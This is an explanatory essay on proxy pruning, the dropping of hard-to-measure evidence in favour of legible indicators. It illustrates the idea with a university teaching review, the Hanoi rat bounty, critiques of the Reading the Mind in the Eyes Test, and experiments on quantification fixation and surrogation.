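# Proxy pruning: how easily measured indicators displace the harder questions behind a goal

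## What proxy pruning means

Proxy pruning is the gradual loss of the harder-to-measure parts of an evaluation, leaving only a few simple indicators that anyone can read and pass on. Higgins, Gillett and colleagues coined the term in *Proxy failure and poor measurement practices in psychological science* (2024) to describe a habit they saw among researchers who check whether psychological tests work. Other researchers soon gave it a wider meaning, which applies to almost any organisation that judges work by numbers.

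Suppose a university department wants to know how well its lecturers teach. In the first year, a senior colleague sits in on three of each lecturer's classes, someone interviews a handful of students, and every student fills in a survey. The department then stops the visits because they take up staff time and two visitors disagreed about the same lecture. The next year it drops the interviews because nobody knows how to compare the notes. By the fourth year, the head of department sees only the average survey rating, in a spreadsheet column still headed "teaching quality". Nobody cheated, and there was a decent reason for each step, but the department no longer collects anything that could show where the ratings are wrong.

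| Term | Meaning | In the teaching review |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The state of affairs that an evaluation or incentive should serve | Students learn from good teaching |
| Proxy | An observable quantity that people use in place of the goal to judge, reward or select | The survey average, and also the visitors' verdicts |
| Legibility | How easily people who do not know the details can observe, compare and communicate a proxy | High for "4.2 out of 5", low for a page of classroom notes |
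| Fidelity | How closely a proxy follows its goal | Hard to know once the visits stop |
| Construct | A quality that nobody can observe directly | Teaching ability |
| Construct validity | The degree to which evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of the construct | The grounds for believing that a lecturer on 4.2 teaches better than one on 3.8 |

An indicator can be both easy to understand and faithful to the goal. In the essay *goodhart as epistemologist*, Davies gives the example of eliminating smallpox, where the number of infections is a simple figure and a very good measure of progress. Problems arise with goals such as teaching or well-being, where the easy figure can fail to track what people care about.

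### A narrow definition and a wide one

The professional standards for construct validity that Higgins and colleagues cite ask psychologists to combine several kinds of evidence with theory into one argument that a score means what its users take it to mean, and to check again, where possible, in each new sample. Some kinds of evidence are much easier to report than others. A correlation between two questionnaires fits into one cell of a table, while an argument about what the construct is may take pages and still leave many readers unconvinced. Higgins and colleagues contend that the field puts legibility ahead of fidelity, overlooks the evidence that is awkward to report, and so accepts scores as valid that the missing evidence might have shown to be invalid. Proxy pruning originally meant this neglect, which weakens the case for trusting a test even when the test itself stays the same.

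Proxy pruning can lead researchers to neglect theory, as some have in work on well-being. They have rated a measure of well-being as better when it correlates more strongly with income, governance and freedom. Nearly everything in that literature correlates with nearly everything else, so a high correlation is easy to find. It is also unclear why a closer tie to income should count in a measure's favour until someone decides whether "well-being" means happiness, life satisfaction, flourishing or the satisfaction of preferences. These researchers relied on the correlations without first settling what they were trying to measure. The use of the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, a popular measure of social understanding, is another example of proxy pruning.

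The commentary was one of 20 on a long article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*. In it, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) argued that a single mechanism lies behind many familiar cases of measures going wrong, from exam drilling to addiction. They named it proxy failure, meaning a partial or complete divergence between proxy and goal. Their reply to the commentators, *Teleonomy, legibility, and diversity* (Braganza, John and colleagues, 2024), lists proxy pruning among the new concepts from the exchange. The reply uses the term for the successive removal of less legible proxies, or aspects of them, until only highly legible proxies remain, which "may however be poor approximations of the goal".

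The narrow definition concerns dropped validity evidence, and the wide one concerns any dropped proxy or part of a proxy. The department that gave up its classroom visits pruned in the wide sense. Another department might only ever have used a survey, but used to check the ratings against how students did in their next course. If it stopped checking, it would have pruned in the narrow sense, even though the survey itself had not changed. The wide definition covers both departments because Higgins and colleagues treat construct validity as itself a proxy for the goal of measuring something nobody can see.

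The word "successively" in the wide definition implies that something fuller existed before, at least as a standard that people recognised. Braganza and colleagues count animal welfare research as a case of pruning because it often relies on stress chemicals such as cortisol, which rises with pleasant excitement as well as with fear. This is a fair criticism of how accurately cortisol tracks welfare, but when a measure is narrow because nobody ever built a wider one, calling it pruned adds little. The definition also says "may", so pruning does not by definition amount to failure, and a pruned proxy can still follow its goal well enough for the job.

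### Why nobody can do without proxies

Pruning starts from proxies, and John and colleagues give three reasons why it is rarely possible to skip them and reward the goal directly.

The first is limited legibility. The running example is Hanoi in 1902, where French colonial officials feared bubonic plague and wanted fewer rats. Nobody could keep a continuous census of the city's rats, and even with a perfect census, the officials would not have known which rat catcher to pay. They paid for dead rats because they could count them.

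Prediction is imperfect too. Every proxy is based on a finite set of past conditions and may fail under new ones. To rule out failure, its designers would have to foresee everything people might do in response to it and all the consequences, which would take near-omniscience in a complicated system.

The remaining reason is the need to choose, and here a little logic helps. Someone who must pick the better of any two options, and do so consistently, needs a ranking without circles: if A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C. For any finite list of options, such a ranking amounts to giving each one a number. Separate criteria do not supply that by themselves. Say three lecturers rank as follows:

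| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classroom visits | A | B | C |
| Interviews | C | A | B |
| Survey | B | C | A |

A beats B on two of the three criteria, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. A department with one prize to award therefore cannot choose a winner by majority of criteria. It has to weight the criteria into a single score or use one criterion alone.

The need to choose explains much of the pull towards one number, but it justifies pruning less than it seems to. Choosing requires one final ranking, which can draw on many kinds of evidence. John and colleagues themselves say that a single score may summarise highly complex information. In the reply, Braganza and colleagues add that using several inputs makes it more likely that the weaknesses of one offset those of another, although the combined score can still fail. A department that drops its interviews because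 it "needs a number" is therefore usually also avoiding the cost of interviews or the difficulty of defending how the inputs are weighted.

### Pruning and gaming

Proxy pruning changes what gets measured, and it can happen without cheating or bad faith. It differs from gaming, the subject of most writing about bad metrics, in which people raise their score on an existing measure without advancing the goal. For example, a lecturer might hand out chocolate before the survey.

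John and colleagues set two conditions for the pressure behind gaming. Rewards or selection must depend on the proxy, and the system must be complex enough to offer ways of producing the proxy that bypass the goal. These are often easier than the ways that serve the goal. Even gaming does not require intent. Addictive drugs, for example, raise the brain's dopamine signal, which John and colleagues describe as a proxy for value. The brain then overvalues the drug, although no part of it intends to deceive another. The pressure does not always separate a proxy from its goal, since other constraints can keep the two close.

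The Hanoi story shows how pruning can make gaming easier, though John and colleagues do not tell it that way. Officials first paid for whole rat corpses. When the heaps became a nuisance, they switched to paying one cent per tail and opened the scheme to the public. A tail does not prove that the rat is dead, so the switch removed the most important part of the proxy for convenience. Soon people saw live rats without tails in the city. Other residents bred rats for the bounty, and when the programme ended they released the now worthless animals and the rat population surged. The switch caused only some of this damage. Cutting off a rat's tail and letting it live made sense only under the tail bounty, but breeders could have sold whole corpses just as well.

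More generally, Higgins and colleagues write that pruning leaves proxies "more susceptible to proxy failure". In the teaching review, for example, a visitor to the lecture might have noticed that the chocolate was more appealing than the teaching.

### Open and closed proxy failure

In their first article, John and colleagues used the term proxy failure only for cases where pursuing a proxy makes the proxy worse. Several commentators also applied it to measures that were simply poor. In their reply, John and colleagues accepted both uses, calling it closed proxy failure when the pursuit degrades the proxy and open proxy failure when the proxy falls short for other reasons.

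The distinction matters because the two kinds of failure can need opposite remedies. If the survey average misleads because only a fifth of students respond, the department might do well to take the survey more seriously, run it in class and extend it to every course. If it misleads because lecturers have begun to mark generously in return for good ratings, giving the survey more weight will lead to more generous marking. Braganza and colleagues discuss a political example, quotas against racism and sexism. One commentator objected that quotas in some Western institutions do nothing for women elsewhere. In their reply, they class this as open failure, which if anything suggests using quotas more widely. But they also grant that quotas could provoke a backlash or create an illusion of success, which would be closed failures. On balance, they think the evidence shows that quotas help.

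Pruning can be an open or a closed failure, depending on how the goal is defined. If psychologists' goal is to understand a trait accurately, test scores that measure it poorly are an open failure, because the trait was hard to observe before anyone tried to understand it. If the goal is to communicate valid constructs in journals, the failure looks closed, because competition for publication favours scores that editors can grasp quickly, and the harder questions about validity drop out. Braganza and colleagues offer both readings but lean towards the second as the general pattern. People first favour the more legible proxy, then use it intensively, and it fails on the same dimensions where they gave up fidelity.

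That flexibility is also a weakness. If a change of frame can move the same facts from open to closed, the label is not enough to decide which remedy to try. That decision can be based on evidence about behaviour, gathered by comparing times or places where the score has large consequences with those where it has small ones. If the score follows the goal equally badly in both, the failure is probably open. If it follows the goal worse where the consequences are larger, something about pursuing the score is causing the failure.

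### Forerunners

The best-known ancestor is Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England. In 1975 he wrote that a "statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when pressure is put on it for control. He was thinking of British monetary policy. Davies explains that the money supply had kept a fairly stable relationship to prices and economic activity until the authorities targeted it to try to steer them. Two decades later the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, following an essay by Keith Hoskin, wrote the popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", as McIntyre (2000) records. Davies objects that this version loses part of Goodhart's point, which was about stand-ins for quantities that policy makers could not observe directly, not about targets as such.

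*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways in which relying heavily on a metric becomes useless or harmful. All of them begin with a metric already in use, but proxy pruning can happen earlier, while people are still deciding what to measure.

In the 1970s, the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt the indicator, and the more the indicator distorts the process it is meant to monitor. This is known as Campbell's law, and the standard example is teaching to the test.

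The McNamara fallacy is the closest of these ideas to pruning. Daniel Yankelovich, who studied American public opinion, named it after Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary for much of the Vietnam War, whose department tracked progress by counting enemy dead. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Daniel Yankelovich* reproduces the passage from a trade magazine of November 1971. It describes four steps: measure what is easy to measure; disregard the rest or give it an arbitrary number; presume that the rest is not very important; and finally say that it does not exist. Yankelovich accepted the first step and called the last one suicide. None of the steps involves gaming a measure. The fallacy goes further than the 2024 definitions in one respect, because it ends with a change in what people believe, whereas a department can prune its teaching review and still know that the survey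 misses a good deal.

### Four questions for any case

Identifying what people dropped requires a point of comparison, such as an earlier and fuller version of the measure, a published standard, or a definition of the construct that plainly covers more than the score does.

The people who make, use and report a measure are often different people, so some of them may not know that a harder question was dropped. A head of department may cancel classroom visits knowing what will be lost, while the dean who later reads the column of averages never knew there had been any visits.

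Some reasons for dropping the harder questions are good. If two visitors cannot agree about the same lecture, their judgments may add mostly noise, and the survey average alone could rank the lecturers better than the full review did.

A narrower measure does not necessarily lead to worse decisions. To show harm, someone has to assess the goal without using the score, for instance by checking how each lecturer's students do in the next course, and find that decisions got worse after the measure was narrowed.

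## The Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test

Each question in the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test (the Eyes Test) shows a black-and-white photograph of someone's eyes and four words, such as "terrified", "upset", "arrogant" and "annoyed". The test taker picks the word that best describes what the person in the photograph is thinking or feeling. There are 36 photographs, and the score is the number of right answers. Simon Baron-Cohen, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, and his colleagues published the current version in 2001. They wanted to detect subtle difficulties that adults might have with theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think and feel. Baron-Cohen had proposed that a deficit in this ability is an underlying cause of autism.

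Researchers have used the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test in more than 1,500 studies, translated it into at least 39 languages and given it to more than 75 clinical populations, according to *Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test Scores Demonstrate Poor Structural Properties* (Higgins, Savalei and colleagues, 2025). The US National Institute of Mental Health endorses it as a "current best option" for assessing how well people understand mental states. Young (2025) writes in *The 'Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test' may be less robust* that it is also widely used in diagnosing autism.

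The photographs came from magazines, and the answer key rests on agreement among viewers. According to some of the test's critics, writing in The Transmitter's *It's past time to stop using the Reading the Mind in the Eyes*, the creators chose a "correct" word and three wrong ones for each photograph and tried them on eight judges. They kept the words if at least five judges picked the correct one and no more than two picked the same wrong one. Otherwise they changed the words and tried again with new judges. According to Higgins, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *The “Reading the Mind in the Eyes” Test shows poor psychometric properties*, the creators then gave 40 questions to 225 people in Britain, 103 of them Cambridge undergraduates. They kept the 36 questions for which at least half of these people chose the target word and no more than a quarter chose the same wrong one.

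Wendy Higgins led both the commentary that introduced proxy pruning and much of the research criticising the test. Other groups have reported similar problems, but a good part of the case against the test comes from Higgins and her collaborators.

### What would justify trusting the score

A score of 30 means that someone matched the answer key 30 times. Interpreting it as a measure of theory of mind requires more evidence, of which there are six main kinds.

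| Kind of evidence | What it should show | What a researcher needs |
|---|---|---|
| Internal consistency | People who do well on some questions tend to do well on the others | The answers already collected |
| Test-retest reliability | The same people get similar scores weeks or months later | A second session with the same people |
| Factor structure | The pattern of answers fits the number of abilities the test should measure | Several hundred people's answers and statistical training |
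| Convergent validity | Scores rise and fall with other measures of the same ability | At least one other test of that ability |
| Discriminant validity | Scores do not simply follow something else, such as vocabulary | Tests of those other things |
| Known-group validity | Groups that differ in the ability get different average scores | Both groups, and separate grounds for thinking that they differ |

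Researchers also need a theory of the construct to interpret correlations. Lee, Nam and Hur (2020), in *Development and validation of the Korean version*, gave the test to 200 young adults and found no significant association with a measure of cognitive empathy. They counted this as discriminant validity, evidence that the test measures something distinct. But cognitive empathy means understanding what others think and feel, which is very close to theory of mind, so another researcher could have counted the same result as a failure of convergent validity. Choosing between these interpretations requires an account of how the two abilities differ.

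The same gap appears in the well-being research that treats a stronger correlation with income as a sign of a better measure. Suppose one questionnaire measures life satisfaction and correlates with income at 0.3, while another measures how people felt yesterday and correlates at 0.1. The first may well be better if well-being means satisfaction with one's circumstances, but if it means feeling good from day to day, money may make little difference and 0.1 may be the more accurate result.

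Internal consistency is much easier to report than a theory, because psychologists usually give a single number, Cronbach's alpha, and accept values of 0.70 or more. For a test of k questions whose answers correlate at r on average, alpha is roughly kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). Ten questions that correlate at 0.07 give an alpha of 0.43, but 36 questions with the same correlation give 0.73. A long test can therefore reach 0.70 even when its questions are only weakly related.

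Known-group evidence also takes almost no extra work if a study already compares patients with healthy volunteers. Retesting takes much more. For *Test-retest reliability of the 'Reading the Mind in the Eyes' test* (2013), Fernández-Abascal, Cabello and colleagues tested 358 undergraduates twice, a year apart. A factor analysis needs no second session, but it produces several measures of fit that can disagree, and interpreting them takes expertise.

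Many researchers add up the answers, report alpha and stop there, partly because of their training. In *Measurement in behavioral sciences* (2023), from the American federation of scientific societies FABBS, the researcher McNeish explains that few graduate programmes teach measurement in depth, and that behavioural scientists often have to handle every stage of a study themselves, where researchers in other fields would work with a statistician.

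### What 1,461 studies reported

Higgins and three co-authors searched 1,461 studies that used the Eyes Test for any of the six kinds of evidence. They found none in 63% of the studies, as the essay in The Transmitter reports. Only 157 studies (10.7%) reported internal consistency. Thirteen (0.9%) examined factor structure, and each of the 13 left out information needed to judge the result, found a poor fit, or did both.

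These counts only partly support the 2024 commentary's explanation that researchers overlook evidence because it is hard to communicate. That would explain why there were only 13 factor analyses, but alpha is easy to compute and read, and nine in ten studies did not report it either. Many authors apparently felt no need to defend the test at all.

*The relationship between subconstructs of empathy and general cognitive ability* explains that researchers commonly omit alpha for tests of emotion recognition, because the tasks are complex and the answers need not correlate closely. Very similar questions also do not necessarily make a test more valid. These are good reasons not to insist on a high alpha, but they make a single total harder to defend, since adding up the answers assumes that they have something in common.

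Other papers cite an alpha calculated from someone else's sample. *Screen exposure and social cognition* (2026), for example, used a 28-picture version of the test with adolescents and cited an alpha of 0.72 from an earlier Turkish study. But alpha describes one group's answers and can differ in another group. In the nine English-language samples that Higgins and colleagues analysed in 2025, it ranged from 0.55 to 0.85.

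### Adding up 36 answers

A total score counts every right answer equally, as if all the questions measured the same skill. Suppose that 18 of the 36 questions depended only on vocabulary and the other 18 only on reading expressions, and that the two skills were unrelated. Two people could both score 24, one with 16 vocabulary questions and eight expression questions right, the other with the reverse. Their equal totals would hide a large difference in the skill the test is meant to measure. Alpha would not reveal the problem, because it would still be 0.79 for the whole test if the questions within each half correlated at 0.2.

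Factor analysis can test whether a single ability lies behind the answers to all 36 questions. If it does, each question has a loading, meaning its correlation with that ability, and the correlation between any two questions should be close to the product of their loadings. A question with a loading of 0.5 shares 25% of its variation with the ability, and one with a loading of 0.3 shares only 9%. Researchers estimate the loadings, use them to calculate the expected correlation for each of the 630 pairs of questions, and compare the results with the actual correlations.

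In their 2022 study, Higgins and colleagues did this with the answers of 1,181 American adults recruited to match the national population. The best statistical fit required 12 factors, seven of which consisted of a single question. A three-factor version was easier to understand, with groups for thoughtful states, negative emotions and flirtation. However, nine questions belonged to none of these groups, and the three factors explained only 20% of the variation. Alpha for the same answers was 0.75, so readers of a paper that reported only alpha could not have detected these problems.

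Even if we take alpha at face value, 0.75 is low for judging one person. Scores in the American sample had a standard deviation of 5.5 points, which implies a standard error of about 2.8 points for each individual. Someone who scored 24 could plausibly have a true score from about 19 to 29. That much measurement error matters less to a researcher comparing the averages of large groups than to a clinician assessing one patient.

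The 2025 study of nine samples, with between 558 and 9,267 people in each, found mixed results for the one-factor model. One index, which compares the model with the assumption that the questions are unrelated, ranged from 0.46 to 0.86, below the usual threshold of 0.95. Two other indices, which measure the errors left over, looked acceptable in seven of the nine samples. Weak correlations between questions help to explain the conflict, because they make the comparison index look worse and the error indices look better. The average correlation was below 0.15 in seven samples.

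Higgins and colleagues found no better model with several factors and provisionally accepted a single factor as the most suitable. Young summarized this as a "no" to whether the test assesses a single ability, which overstates the finding a little. One ability may underlie the answers, but if so, most of them carry little information about it. In the median sample, a third of the questions had loadings below 0.3.

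Greenberg and colleagues claimed "robust validation" for the test after a study in 57 countries, and described its reliability as acceptable to good. Higgins, Savalei and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of the reading the mind in the eyes test*, pointed out that the study gave two very different sets of reliability figures. Reliability was between 0.74 and 0.80 when every systematic source of variation in the scores was counted, but only between 0.32 and 0.50 when the calculation was limited to the general factor that all the questions share. At most half of the variation in scores therefore came from the factor that should represent theory of mind, and the differences between men and women in the study could partly reflect something other than theory of mind.

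### What the score might be measuring

According to the critics in The Transmitter, the first study asking people to describe the photographs in their own words was not published until 2019. Fewer than 10% of the answers meant something similar to the "correct" word, and only 40% agreed with the key on whether the state of mind was positive, negative or neutral. When people choose from four words, they match the key about 70% of the time, so the choices must account for much of their success. Participants in another study rated one of the photographs as positive on average, although all four of its words are negative. Many people still pick "distrustful", the official answer, perhaps because it seems the least bad option.

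Choosing between such words requires vocabulary, and Eyes Test scores correlate with vocabulary. Hafner, Johnson and colleagues also found, in *A multi-site psychometric evaluation*, that familiarity with the words affected scores, and they proposed changes to the test.

The main evidence for the test has been that autistic people tend to score lower. The 2001 study had only 15 autistic participants, but *The “Reading the Mind in the Eyes” Test* (Baron-Cohen, Bowen and colleagues, 2015) reported on about 400 autistic men and women. The main difficulty now is that a low score can have several causes. Some autistic people find looking at eyes unpleasant. Many also have alexithymia, a difficulty in recognising and describing emotions, which one earlier study found to predict Eyes Test scores better than an autism diagnosis did. People with schizophrenia, anorexia or brain injuries have also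 scored lower.

The argument from autism can also become circular. Psychologists have used autistic people's low scores as evidence both that the test measures theory of mind and that autistic people have trouble with theory of mind. One of those claims needs independent evidence before it can support the other.

### The dispute over abandoning the test

Higgins and her co-authors concluded from their review of the 1,461 studies that researchers should stop using the test. Murphy and Hall (2024), in *How a strong measurement validity review can go astray*, called that advice unwarranted, arguing that the review confused poor reporting by the test's users with poor validity of the test. They are right about this, and we cannot judge from the 63% figure alone whether the scores are valid. But their objection does not apply to the factor analyses or the study with free descriptions, which tested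 the scores and the answer key directly.

They also argued that the review relied too heavily on internal consistency and factor analysis, and that links between the scores and other measures deserve at least as much attention. They thought the evidence as a whole supported the test as a measure of emotion recognition. Higgins and her co-authors replied within two weeks in *Why most research based on the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test* (2024), which the journal printed in February 2025. They said they had also weighed evidence from outside the test and evidence about how people answer the questions, and they repeated their advice to stop using the test as a measure of social cognitive ability.

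The two sides are partly answering different questions. Recognising an emotion in a face is a narrower skill than working out what someone believes or intends. A meta-analysis found that Eyes Test scores correlate more strongly with tests of emotion perception than with tests of theory of mind. That supports Murphy and Hall's interpretation, but gives little support to the conclusions about theory of mind that many researchers have drawn from the test.

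They also disagree about which analysis should come first. In their 2025 study, Higgins and colleagues say that researchers should check the structure of the scores before interpreting how they correlate with other measures. Following this rule strictly would discard useful information. Random noise usually weakens correlations, so a consistent correlation between a noisy score and other emotion tests is still informative. It doesn't show what causes the correlation, though. If the Eyes Test and the other tests all require a good vocabulary, vocabulary could account for some of it.

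Later work on similar tests suggests that more data may not settle the argument. *Points of contention in measure evaluation*, a reply in a 2025 exchange about measures of mindreading, traces some of the disagreement to different concepts of validity. One side starts from construct validity, while the other is closer to content validity, which concerns whether the questions adequately represent the ability. *Measurement of mentalizing* (2025), a systematic review, describes mentalizing, a concept closely related to theory of mind, as having several dimensions and varying from one relationship to another. If that is right, a single total score would be a doubtful measure of it even with better photographs and a better answer key.

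The studies in this dispute examine test scores, not how clinicians used them. They give good reason to doubt many published conclusions about theory of mind, but they do not show that any patient received a worse diagnosis because of the test.

### Dropped, or never asked?

Under the wide definition of proxy pruning, less legible evidence drops out step by step. In the history of the Eyes Test, evidence mostly accumulated instead. The first version, from 1997, had 25 questions with only two words each, and its creators replaced it because it was too easy. Their 2001 paper did not examine internal consistency, retest reliability or factor structure. Baron-Cohen co-authored the one-year retest published in 2013. Olderbak, Wilhelm and colleagues still wrote in *A psychometric analysis of the reading the mind in the eyes test* (2015) that little was known about the test's psychometric properties.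 Much of the evidence that professional standards call for is missing, but most of it had never existed. The 63% figure cannot show a decline either, because it pools studies from different years.

The test's creators had made sure that each question had a clear majority answer, but later researchers rarely reported whether this was true of their own participants. In the American sample, eight of the 36 questions failed the original criteria. In a study in China, more than 60% of participants chose a "wrong" word and fewer than 30% chose the target, so the researchers changed the answer key. Three of the nine datasets in the 2025 study recorded only whether each answer was right, so they can't be used to check how many people chose the same wrong word.

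Papers also left out inconvenient details when they cited one another. *Does Having a Sibling Affect Autistic People's Empathy?* cites the 57-country study as evidence that the test has good reliability and that large studies have validated it, but omits the figures of 0.32 to 0.50. This omission is a much better example of pruning than the gaps in the 2001 paper, because the less convenient evidence had already been published.

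Because of the same mixture, Braganza and colleagues can read psychology's neglect of validity evidence as either open or closed failure. The Eyes Test fits the open reading because theory of mind is hard to observe and the answer key was questionable before the test became popular. It also fits the closed reading, since researchers took the popular test into new languages and patient groups where few people checked the key, and each published study gave the next one something to cite. Higgins and colleagues lean toward the closed reading in the 2024 commentary, arguing that attention moves away from the underlying construct once test scores become targets. Braganza and colleagues add that psychologists often trust an unproven measure because it correlates with an older unproven one.

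If the failure is open, a better test and more validity studies might be enough. If it is closed, researchers could end up using a better test with just as little validity evidence, unless journals start to ask for it. Sorting the 1,461 studies by year would help to tell which it is. If the share reporting validity evidence fell as the test became popular, that would favour the closed reading. If the share was just as low in the early years, that would suggest researchers had never asked for much evidence.

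## Why people follow the number, and when they are right to

A score is usually cheaper to produce than the evidence it displaces, more familiar to its readers and easier to defend. In *Does counting change what counts?*, Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of presenting information as a number from these other differences. They ran 21 experiments with more than 23,000 participants and registered their plans for each one before collecting the data. In nearly all of them, people faced a trade-off between two qualities, such as price and comfort. The researchers randomly assigned one quality to appear as a number and the other to appear in words or pictures.

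In 20 of the 21 experiments, people's choices shifted towards whichever option did better on the attribute expressed in numbers. Chang and colleagues call this quantification fixation. The remaining experiment tested one possible explanation.

### Two hotels

In the first experiment, 1,000 people imagined booking a holiday with their partner. Hotel Luxe cost $400 a night and had five stars, while Hotel Milton cost $100 and had three. Half the participants saw the prices in dollars and the ratings as rows of star icons. The other half saw the prices as rows of cash symbols and the ratings as numbers, 5.0 and 3.0. Everyone knew that prices on the site ran from $100 to $500, so they could work out that each symbol stood for about $100.

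When the ratings were numeric, 51.6% of people chose Hotel Luxe, compared with 33.0% when the prices were numeric. Both groups saw the same hotels and were assigned at random, so the difference in presentation caused the gap of 18.6 percentage points. The gap does not show which group chose better, because there is no correct price for two extra stars.

People also did this in a follow-up where each participant saw only one hotel and decided whether to book it. For Hotel Luxe, 72.4% said yes when the rating was numeric and 40.2% when the price was numeric. Bookings for Hotel Milton hardly changed.

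Icons are a weakness in these designs because $100 and $400 may look further apart than one cash symbol and four. Chang and colleagues therefore ran other experiments with letter grades, verbal labels and partly filled bars, and they still found the shift. The table shows how many people chose one of the two options, depending on which of its attributes was shown as a number.

| Choice | Option | Its stronger side was numeric | Its weaker side was numeric |
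|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel | Better rated, dearer | 51.6% | 33.0% |
| Summer intern | Better at management, worse at calculus | 83.8% | 68.9% |
| Conference site | Better connected, less sustainable | 78.0% | 60.8% |
| Worker to hire, for real pay | Better at a "maths game", worse at an "angles game" | 66.5% | 54.5% |
| Charity, real donation, in person | Better on finance, worse on culture | 56.7% | 41.4% |
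| Charity, real donation, US national sample | Better on finance, worse on culture | 56.0% | 25.9% |

The intern experiment compared letter grades with percentage ranges, such as "A" with "93–97%", and most people know both. In the conference experiment, participants had a key in front of them that translated every verbal label into its score, with "excellent" equal to 5. They still gave the words less weight, even though they had the information they needed to interpret them.

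### A promotion with two baselines

The hotel result doesn't show which group's preferences the format distorted, or whether it distorted both. To find out, Chang and colleagues asked 2,000 people to choose which of two software engineers to promote. One had a 95% chance of advancing through the company and a 70% chance of staying. The other had an 80% chance of advancing and a 90% chance of staying. The verbal versions used phrases such as "almost certain" for 95% and "likely" for 70%, and again included a key.

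| How participants saw the two chances | Chose the engineer likelier to advance |
|---|---|
| Both in words | 32.7% |
| Both in numbers | 27.9% |
| Advancement in numbers, staying in words | 44.2% |
| Staying in numbers, advancement in words | 21.8% |

Choices did not differ significantly between the two baselines, but they shifted away from both in each mixed format. People therefore chose much the same way with words as with numbers, as long as both qualities were presented in the same form.

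Most organisations use the mixed form. A head of department who reads "4.2 out of 5" beside a page of classroom notes is in the same position as the participants in the last two rows. The experiment suggests putting both in the same form, but that works only if someone can translate one into the other. "Likely" had an agreed value of 70%, whereas classroom notes have none, and a visitor who has to reduce them to a 3 or a 4 may lose the details that made the visit worthwhile.

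### When the money is real

People may choose less carefully when nothing is at stake, so Chang and colleagues also paid people for choosing well. In the hiring experiment, 1,000 participants each picked one of two real online workers and earned five cents for every question that worker had answered correctly in a trivia quiz. They could not see the quiz scores, only each worker's results in two other games, one shown as a number and the other as a partly filled bar.

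Results from the maths game predicted trivia performance better than results from the angles game. Participants who saw the maths score as a number earned 28 cents on average, while those who saw the angles score as a number earned 26 cents, a small difference of about 6%. Following the number therefore cost people money when the experimenters had quantified the weaker predictor, and helped them when the experimenters had quantified the stronger one.

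The donation experiments had no right answer, but they involved real charities. Participants directed one dollar to either the Natural Resources Defense Council, which scored higher on accountability and finance, or the Nature Conservancy, which scored higher on culture and community. The shift appeared among 701 people tested in person and was about twice as large in a national sample of 602. A version that recruited voters through Facebook and Instagram ads is weaker evidence. It attracted 236 people instead of the planned 1,000, and its gap of about 13 points was similar to the others but fell just short of statistical significance.

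### Ease of comparison

Chang and colleagues attribute much of the effect to "comparison fluency", their term for how easily people can judge the difference between two things. Subtracting 70 from 90 is easy, but to compare "likely" with "highly likely", people may first have to turn the words back into numbers.

If numbers sway people because they are easy to take in, awkward numbers should sway them less. In an experiment with 2,000 people choosing between two park projects, some saw scores of 75/100 and 25/100, while others saw the same values as 51/68 and 23/92. With the round numbers, 84.1% chose the project with the greater benefit when benefit was given as a number, compared with 75.0% when efficiency was. With the awkward fractions the gap reversed, to 72.7% and 78.4%. Numbers had an advantage only when people could take them in at a glance, which is close to what legibility means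 for proxies.

In the national sample, participants took a short test of numerical ability and rated how comfortable they felt with numbers. Test scores made no detectable difference to quantification fixation, but each extra point of comfort on a six-point scale went with roughly ten more percentage points of the effect. This is awkward for organisations because they tend to give numerical work to people who like it.

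A more charitable explanation is that people treat a number as a hint about what matters. If someone measured the price exactly, price may be what matters. The *Supplementary Materials for “Does counting change what counts?”* describe a test of this with 500 people, who saw a blank template for restaurant listings and said whether cost or travel time mattered more. When the template indicated that cost would be given in dollars, 72.4% chose cost, compared with 76.4% when it indicated that travel time would be given in minutes. Numbers did not make cost seem more important. Yet in the matching choice experiment, the share choosing the cheaper, more distant restaurant rose from 59.4% to 85.4% when cost was numeric.

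That check covers one scenario, and participants answered before they saw any actual prices. It also doesn't rule out that people find numbers more trustworthy, a related explanation that Chang and colleagues leave to future research. Better memory for numbers may also contribute a little. Participants recalled 93.3% of the numeric values and 91.7% of the others, a marginal difference, but differences in recall did not account for their choices. Haste is a less likely cause, since the effect remained when participants had to wait ten seconds before choosing.

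### From underweighting to removal

Participants in these experiments gave information less weight when it appeared in words or pictures than when it appeared as a number. The words and pictures stayed on the page throughout, and nobody had to decide whether to keep paying for them. Quantification fixation therefore explains why evidence that isn't expressed in numbers loses influence. Pruning goes further, because someone stops collecting or reporting that evidence.

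A bias towards numbers could easily lead a department to stop collecting classroom notes. If the notes hardly ever change which lecturer gets the prize, the head of department will see a costly exercise that makes no difference, and cancelling it will seem sensible. This is an inference from the experiments, though, and the head might cancel it for other reasons, such as saving staff time, without any bias towards numbers.

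The experimental materials also differ from most real evidence. Chang and colleagues took care to make the verbal and numeric versions carry the same information, whereas classroom notes contain things that the survey average does not. This makes ignoring the notes a more serious mistake, but it may also make them harder to ignore. As Chang and colleagues point out, the story of one victim often moves people more than statistics about thousands. People would probably still pay attention to a vivid note about a lecturer who reduced a student to tears, whatever average appeared beside it.

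### Mistaking the measure for the strategy

A manager can also forget that a number stands for something else, which goes further than giving it too much weight. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) named this surrogation in *Lost in Translation*, and define it as acting as though a measure were the thing it represents. A company might decide to please its customers and track its progress with a survey. The managers surrogate if they come to treat a high score as the strategy, and so approve a plan that raises the score but annoys the customers.

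Choi and colleagues expected surrogation to depend on how many measures determined a manager's pay. They drew on Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick's idea of attribute substitution, in which people faced with a hard question unknowingly answer an easier one. A bonus tied to one measure makes the substitution easy by keeping that measure in view, while using several measures of the same strategy reminds managers that none of them captures all of it. In two experiments, managers did surrogate more when their pay depended on one measure than on several.

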